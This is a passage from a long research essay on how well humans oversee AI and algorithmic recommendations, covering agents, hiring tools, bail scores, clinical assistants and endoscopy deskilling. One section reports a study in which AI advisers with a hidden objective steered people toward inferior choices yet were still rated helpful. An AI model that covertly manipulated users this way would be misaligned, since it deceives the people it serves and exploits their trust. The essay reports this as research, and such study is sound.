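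Most importantly, the researchers had told the agent to advocate. An ordinary agent might state its preferences less forcefully, or set out both options, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned leaning, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In the trial, the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions. If ten firms used the same agent, it could push them all in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

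There is also evidence from decisions where one option was worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, they shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 86.8 and 78.9 per cent of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. Unlike Claude Code in the farming trial, these advisers were designed to mislead, but the ratings suggest that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether advice has served them well.

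### The analysts who worked without AI

The agent may also have prevented many mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

新智元's *现实版"思想钢印"！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report, says the group without AI had only 11 people, so the percentages correspond to 6 flawed analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50. The true rate of flawed analyses without AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 83 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is well above 6 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But 新智元's wording suggests that these analysts chose to work without AI. If so, the coin flips randomised the agent's leanings but not who used the agent, and the two groups may have differed in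 skill or in how they worked.

Still, a large benefit is believable, since capable agents tend to avoid coding errors. An employer might reasonably accept analyses with fewer mistakes and less of the analyst's own judgement. But the cooperative's board would need to know about this trade-off, because it hired an analyst partly to decide what productivity should mean.

### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

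Hiring decisions can be discriminatory as a group even when each one is defensible on its own. If two applicants are equally qualified, choosing either is defensible, but an employer who always chooses the white applicant is discriminating.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants went through several rounds, first choosing without AI and then with recommendations from a simulated language model that were racially neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The experiment imposed a time limit because real screeners typically spend about a minute on each CV, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

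University of Washington (2025), Wilson's employer, reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. Their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's, so human review removed very little of the bias. The effect was strongest for high-status jobs.

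The equal rates without AI mean that the participants, taken together, had shown no racial preference in these choices until the biased recommendations created one. An organisation could not have relied on reviewers like these participants to correct a biased system, even though they started out fair.

According to the trade publication HR Dive, bias fell slightly, by 13 per cent, among participants who began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal a person's unconscious biases. The improvement is perhaps surprising, since the bias came from the AI. Wilson also suggested that employers use better models. The experiment supports this more strongly than it supports the test, because participants made balanced choices without any training when the AI was neutral.

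Simulated recommendations let the researchers control the bias precisely, but participants had no colleagues to consult, no interviews to hold and no responsibility for the people they chose. The university's account does not describe them as recruiters either. Professionals with more at stake might resist biased recommendations more, although a minute per CV leaves little time to do so.

Every chosen candidate was qualified, so each decision looked sound on its own. A reviewer or manager could find this problem only by comparing selection rates across many decisions, preferably against the rates the same reviewers produce without AI.

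### Experts who did not finish

Professionals do sometimes resist an agent's choices, and a small study from October 2026 shows that this can have drawbacks for them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with a coding agent. Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how the participants rated their own data-science skills.

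Every participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that the company had used in hiring, where candidates got several days. The instructions stated that the data did not record whether anyone had left, so participants needed a stand-in. There is no single right way to construct one, but the agent's default method was wrong. It defined likely leavers using certain variables, then used the same variables to predict them. For example, if it labelled everyone with short working hours a leaver, it could "predict" leavers from their hours almost perfectly. The resulting accuracy of 90 per cent or more does not measure how well the model predicts who will actually leave.

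Novices' work was on average 14.6 percentage points more complete than experts' work. Half of the novices produced a working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But when the researchers asked participants about the model they had built, experts scored 51 per cent for understanding and novices 22 per cent. The four participants who directed the method themselves and criticised the agent's work in detail were all experts, and on average they completed only 16 per cent of the task.

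One expert data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had finished only an eighth of it. A designer sent the agent two messages. The first gave the full instructions and asked for a plan, and the second asked whether the result met the requirements. The designer's work was complete, but he or she could not explain how the model worked and had not realised that the data lacked the crucial variable.

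Experts did not always scrutinise the work. Three of the eight scored zero for understanding, and one of those three had handed the work to several agents and run out of time before reviewing it. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11, including four experts, had the circular one, and none of them noticed the problem. Two participants who asked agents to check the work got complete results, but the checks missed the circularity.

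A second exercise, without AI, suggests why such faults get through. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis written in advance. Seventy per cent noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who did not use the tool it was studying, an exclusion the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that the text treated correlations as small as −0.005, which is practically zero, as meaningful negative ones. Even a careful reader can miss that kind of error without comparing the report's claims with its numbers.

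Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people from one company. The time limit also makes the conflict between finishing and understanding look sharper than it would over several days. But deadlines are common, and an employer who judged these participants by the work they finished would have preferred the designer to the data scientist.

### What written reasons can prove

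An organisation worried that reviewers sign off without judging the work themselves might require them to write down their reasons. Tan's framework already requires this for an authorised release. Written reasons look like good evidence of independent judgement, because writing a justification requires thought, unlike clicking a button.

The farming trial is a problem for this view. Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. If the coin tosses had come out differently, many of the same analysts would presumably have justified the opposite choices just as fluently.

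The analysts were not necessarily dishonest. People naturally repeat arguments they find convincing, and someone asked to justify a statistical method may think only its merits are relevant, not where the idea came from. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which experienced estate agents and students valued houses whose listing prices the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the houses' features and their own professional judgement.

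People also misjudge how much they delegate. Ma and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything themselves, then rated what they actually did. Seven of the twelve novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. Answers to a question like "How much did you rely on AI?" on an approval form would be subject to the same error.

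Requiring written reasons still has some use, because it can reveal that a reviewer does not understand what she is approving. The designer who could not explain the model, for example, would have struggled to fill in the form honestly. Written reasons also give colleagues an argument to challenge. But they cannot show whether a reviewer reached the conclusion herself or adopted it from the agent along with its reasons, and an agent can supply reasons for either option within seconds.

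A better record would include something the agent's argument could not have supplied. The reviewer could note her preference before the agent gives its own, as in the cognitive forcing trials. She could also record the best case for the option she rejected, though she might get that from the agent too. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their trial tested neither change.

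Turner wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, which an agent can often work out with little effort. The cooperative's four analytical decisions, with two options each, allow 2⁴ = 16 different analyses. If the gain is above the board's threshold in all 16, whether the analyst deferred made little difference to the recommendation. If it is above the threshold in only eight, the recommendation depends on what the board means by productivity and whose farms it cares about. The analyst can then take those questions back to the board instead of letting the agent settle them.

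An organisation could also measure deference directly by copying the trial. It would randomise which option its agent favours on a sample of decisions, then compare the choices people make. With 200 unrelated decisions, and the agent favouring each option in half of them, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points would occur by chance only one time in twenty if the agent had no influence. An effect near 72 points would therefore be unmistakable. The test is acceptable only where both options are defensible, and the organisation should not let the agent decide which cases qualify.

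## Records and field trials of systems in use

An organisation that has never randomised its AI's advice still has work records that usually show how often people agreed with or overrode the AI, how long each case took and, sometimes, what happened afterwards. These records are valuable because they cover professionals handling real cases, but they are harder to interpret than an experiment with known answers.

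### What agreement can hide

Software developers who use coding agents leave some of the simplest records. The agent asks permission before it takes certain actions, such as running a command, and the developer approves or refuses. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of these requests.

Approval fatigue would produce that rate, but so would careful review if the agent mostly asked to do sensible things. As with the two radiologists who had the same override rate, we cannot tell from the rate alone whether the developers were careful or tired.

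The time a developer takes to approve a request is weak evidence of whether they reviewed it. Two seconds is enough to check a request to list the files in a folder, but not to read a long script. A slow approval, however, may only mean that the developer was doing something else.

In June 2017, the risk tool that American immigration officers used when deciding whom to detain stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did choose release. Before the change, officers might have agreed with the tool because they had reached the same conclusions on their own about who was safe to release. That explanation is much less plausible after the change, because the officers' decisions largely followed the new recommendations.

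### Bail judges in Kentucky

American courts have the longest records of professionals working with an algorithm. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. These tools are much simpler than today's AI, but the judge is in a similar position to a professional using AI, with a recommendation to consider and the authority to reject it.

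Kentucky made such a score a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. An evaluation that covered only the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

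Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which Kentucky judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) explains that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant's risk. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release.

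This influence differs from automation bias, because a judge could consider every case carefully and still decide differently because the blame would fall elsewhere. Political pressure can also discourage judges from following the tool. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarises a report by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who concluded that risk assessments had not meaningfully reduced incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia because judges there had incentives to appear tough on crime.

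The court file may not show how a risk score affected a judge's decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge mentions the score only when it supports her decision, her written reasons will suggest that she agrees with it more than she does.

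### The missing-outcome problem

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without them. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 83 of 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten whom the algorithm would have detained and detains ten whom it would have released. Two of the ten she released miss court or are arrested again. She chose better than the algorithm if more than two of the ten she detained would have done the same, and worse if fewer would have. Nobody can observe how many would have, because those ten people were in jail.

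The same gap exists wherever a decision prevents the outcome that would test it. An employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and an insurer seldom learns whether a treatment it refused to pay for would have worked.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges had a narrow legal duty to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. They overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

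The estimate relies on cases being assigned according to who was on shift, so that, for any given shift and period, each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Cases from judges who released nearly everyone show how defendants behave when free, including the kind that stricter colleagues would have detained. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk-score cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as each judge did. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates the judge's skill from her strictness.

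The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. If that average applied evenly to everyone released, it would mean roughly 750 more defendants missed court or were arrested again during the study. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 per cent figure in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

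If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have missed court or been arrested. Detaining people at random would leave that rate unchanged among those released. The estimated rate was 13.8 per cent among defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and the actual rate was about 16 per cent among those the judges released. So the algorithm improved on random detention by only about one percentage point, and most of its advantage over the judges came from the judges doing worse than random.

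These estimates depend on extending the line correctly. A more flexible method gave 13.5 and 12.8 per cent instead of 14.7 and 13.8, though the main conclusions held under several alternatives. Without any such method, Angelova and colleagues could only place the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 per cent, by assuming that either none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since it depends partly on where the police are looking.

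The remaining 10 per cent of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. Most of the estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify them.

The judges in this court exercised control over the decisions. They used their formal authority to override the algorithm thousands of times, which changed who went to jail. On average, their overrides made the decisions worse by the standard the law set. Requiring them to follow the algorithm would have reduced misconduct, but it would also have prevented the helpful overrides made by a few judges.

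### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Evidence from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Screeners there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used county records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a fault in this tool to study its wrong recommendations. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the scores that screeners should have seen, so they could identify wrong recommendations without knowing what would have happened to each child. This avoids much of the missing-outcome problem.

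The screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is the strongest field evidence that professionals can resist an algorithm's errors in ordinary work.

The screeners could do so because the fault affected the tool's calculation but not their own evidence. A screener heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's history herself. If she gave enough weight to what she had heard and read, she would depart from mistaken scores more often than from sound ones, even without noticing the errors.

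This kind of error may be unusually easy to resist. Errors in the county's records, by contrast, could mislead both the tool and the screener. "Wrong" here means different from the score a working tool would have produced, and even a working tool's score could be a poor estimate of the danger to a child. The study shows that screeners kept some independence from the displayed score, but it does not measure how many children were safer as a result.

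### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Neither the judges nor the screeners worked with a language model. The best field evidence on language models comes from a randomised trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The trial studied clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a senior doctor to consult. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, while 51 worked without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from the assistant with one patient would probably carry over to others.

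As an officer filled in the patient's record, the assistant read the entries and, without being asked, displayed a green, yellow or red light, with red for critical concerns. She could accept its suggestions, change them or ignore them. The arrangement resembles human-first order, because the assistant responded to an assessment that the officer had begun to write down. If she paid no attention to the assistant, her own mistakes would stand, whereas an inattentive reviewer at an ordinary approval gate lets the AI's mistakes through.

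An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases.

Ignored alerts cannot account for most of the 716 unjustified responses. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the other 484 came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, most of these officers had presumably acted on only part of a sound recommendation. They may have had reasons that the panel could not see, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Still, underusing good advice seems to have been a bigger problem in this setting than accepting bad advice.

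The main outcome Agweyu and colleagues measured was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the assistant (2.2 per cent) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 24 saw one without it.

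The assistant might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but too small to detect a small improvement or rare harms.

The written records improved much more clearly. In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 70 per cent higher with the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues take this as evidence of better care. It may be, but officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better notes could reflect the assistant's work more than the officer's. The trial found no significant difference in how appropriately officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or in how they treated high blood pressure.

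In an earlier study in the same network, clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). Patients reported only small, non-significant differences in how they fared. A hospital that judged such a tool by its records alone would probably conclude that it helped patients more than anyone has yet shown.

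Neither result measures how often clinicians catch the assistant's mistakes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics that comes closer. An assistant there gave actively harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of consultations, most often about medication. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 59 per cent of those cases, or about 46 of every 1,000 consultations. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in the other 41 per cent of cases, which is close to the dermatology physicians' 34 per cent catch rate, though the two measures differ. Clinicians who adopted part of the harmful advice may have taken only the harmless part.

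### Doctors and AI in virtual urgent care

Researchers can also compare an AI's first recommendation with the doctor's final decision. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) did this for 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Each patient answered questions from an AI, which offered the doctor a diagnosis and treatment plan before the doctor saw the patient by video. The doctor's decision agreed with the AI's recommendation in 57 per cent of visits. Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 per cent of visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67 per cent. The experts preferred the AI's recommendation in 21 per cent of visits and the doctor's decision in 11 per cent.

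The researchers did not know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations. The record would be the same whether a doctor never opened the advice or read it and rejected it. The study therefore compares two opinions more than it tests oversight, and it does not show that the doctors overruled a better adviser. The experts also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

It is also debatable which recommendation is better. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models favour more tests and referrals than the treating physicians do, which substantially increases the projected cost of care. It also cites a study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than an AI's. An expert who rates a plan by its thoroughness may therefore undervalue a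 doctor's decision to leave something out.

### Recruiters and an optional shortlist

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has given them a list of 100 candidates for each job before they start their own search. They can use the list or ignore it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months to see how these choices affected women. Kaya works for Jobindex.

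The ratio is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contacted 80 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top choices, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when the recruiter consulted the list | 0.85 |
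| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiter's own later search | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced fairer lists than either did alone. The comparison with people alone is doubtful, because recruiters chose when to consult the AI, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's own top choices had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters consulted it. Since the average for all jobs was 0.70, the ratio on the other jobs must have been about 0.68. The AI's choices were therefore about 0.03 closer to parity on the jobs where recruiters consulted it, which could explain most of the 0.04 difference between recruiters who used its list and those who did not.

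Comparing recruiters with the AI on the same jobs is more convincing. When recruiters consulted the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 for its top choices, 0.79 for the people they contacted from it, and 0.85 for everyone they contacted. The recruiters' judgement clearly changed who heard about a job. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, by contrast, people followed a severely biased AI about 90 per cent of the time.

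Unlike those participants, the Danish recruiters did this work for a living, were free to ignore the list, and could search for candidates the AI had left out. They probably were not deliberately balancing the numbers in most cases, since Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers used candidates' self-reported gender or, where that was missing, inferred it from first names.

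Parity is also a limited standard, because the ratio compares women and men in the whole database rather than among people qualified for each vacancy. It therefore depends partly on whether employers were looking for electricians or nurses. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired. Candidates' positive replies were almost unrelated to the ratio, so they give no sign that more balanced lists were less suitable.

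### Workload, information and the cost of disagreeing

These professionals differed in how much time they had, though none of the studies varied it at random. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided beforehand from a written report. Consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without the assistant. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that this explains why the gender ratio varied from month to month. The candidates whom recruiters examined most closely were also the nearest to gender parity. This fits the idea that scrutiny takes time, but recruiters may spend longer on people they already prefer.

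Independent information seems to matter more, although having it is not enough. The screeners in Allegheny County could rely on the caller's account when the score was wrong. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm did not use, including a description of the charges and notes from a court officer, but most of them made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave weight to the defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. An organisation that keeps people in a process because they have extra information should therefore find out which of that information is predictive.

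The consequences of disagreeing with the algorithm pushed judges toward release in some cases and detention in others. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release gave them some protection from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but soon returned to normal. Misconduct barely changed. The judges had the same tool and presumably the same skill throughout, so their agreement with the algorithm rose for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Allegheny's screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to disagree and still resisted wrong scores, which suggests that a modest deterrent does not necessarily stop people with good evidence from disagreeing. Developers face a smaller but constant deterrent, because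 refusing an agent's request may stop its work.

Professionals also differ in what they learn from their decisions. A developer may find out within minutes that an approved command broke something. A bail judge hears when defendants she released are arrested again, but never learns which of those she detained would have caused no trouble. This could easily make her too cautious. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A court could partly correct this by showing each judge how the kinds of defendants she usually detains behave when her colleagues release them.

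## What long use does to reviewers' skill and attention

Poor feedback may stop reviewers from improving with experience, and long use of an AI could weaken their skill, their attention or both. An approval gate depends on a reviewer who can recognise a wrong answer and is paying enough attention to notice it.

### Lack of practice and rare errors

A radiologist who once read 50 scans a day and now approves 50 AI reports gets less practice at finding bleeds herself. The resulting loss of skill, which researchers call deskilling, would lower her accuracy even when she worked alone and tried hard, and she would need practice to recover. A trainee who learned the job with the AI might never acquire the skill.

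She could also keep her skill but stop using it. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of its reports and she catches 60 per cent of its errors. She will find nothing wrong in about one working week out of five. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, she will find nothing wrong in about six weeks out of seven. After enough uneventful weeks, she may expect no errors and look less carefully. The tedium that Bainbridge described in control rooms and the weaker incentive to check an accurate AI could also reduce her attention. Unlike lost skill, lost attention might return after a rest or an unexpected error.

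### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

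Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

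| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to about 10.5). It fell in all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the study does not show that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

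Other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline was larger in the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly reflect unusually good months before they began using AI.

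The bottom row of the table shows that even with AI, the detection rate was lower than before AI was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant. A change in the patients would explain why both later rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that AI may look better in randomised trials than it really is, because using it has already made the doctors in the unaided group worse.

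If the AI did cause the decline, lost skill is probably not the main reason. The doctors averaged only about 40 AI-assisted colonoscopies each during the later period, and skills built over decades are unlikely to fade that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

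### Studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies found no such effect.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

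| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harmful effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI completely.

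The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of them also performed at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

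*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. They rose among doctors who had started with high rates and stayed about the same among those who had started with low rates. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study had excluded beginners. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could have hidden a small harmful effect.

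A Canadian study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, provides clearer evidence about attention. The researchers sorted 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's working day. In the first three procedures, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9 per cent with AI and 39.4 per cent without it. From the fourth procedure on, the advantage disappeared, with rates of 39.9 per cent with AI and 40.9 per cent without it.

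General tiredness cannot easily explain this decline, because it should have lowered the unaided rate too. The researchers suspected that doctors grew tired of the system's repeated alerts. Doctors don't lose a skill within a few hours, so this looks like a problem of attention. However, the study was observational, and patients with later appointments may have differed from those seen earlier.

None of these studies tested how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes. Doctors who use AI during a colonoscopy still steer the camera and inspect the bowel themselves, so they keep practising. Someone who only approves finished reports gets much less practice, so the encouraging results from Norway and Japan may not apply to an approval gate.

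### Learners and other professions

Trainees have the most to gain from AI in the short term. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It concludes that the priority for future research is how they perform unaided after training. The Norwegian trial partly answers this question, since its inexperienced doctors neither lost skill nor kept the improvement.

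Outside medicine, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports early evidence of skill loss among software engineers. It also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of American nurses and 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey shows that the worry is common, but it cannot establish skill loss, because people may not notice their own decline or may fear one that has not happened.

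Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

This argument is reasonable for skills kept as a fallback, because better technology can make the fallback unnecessary, but it works less well for oversight. A radiologist who reviews an AI's reports needs to be able to read scans every day, not only when the AI breaks down. If she loses that ability, the hospital can still trust the AI, but it should no longer count her approval as an independent check.

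### Oversight as a job

Reviewers may also stop paying attention because the work is unpleasant or seems pointless. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, where their judgement could make a difference.

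The participants wanted to know their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully and to be able to consult other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with research on job design to produce twelve recommendations for oversight software. The workshops covered a single short task, so they could not show how people feel after months of such work.

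*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a real oversight job followed for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, they would have covered about 480 of the 2,493 conversations in twelve weeks, even if no two tutors picked the same one.

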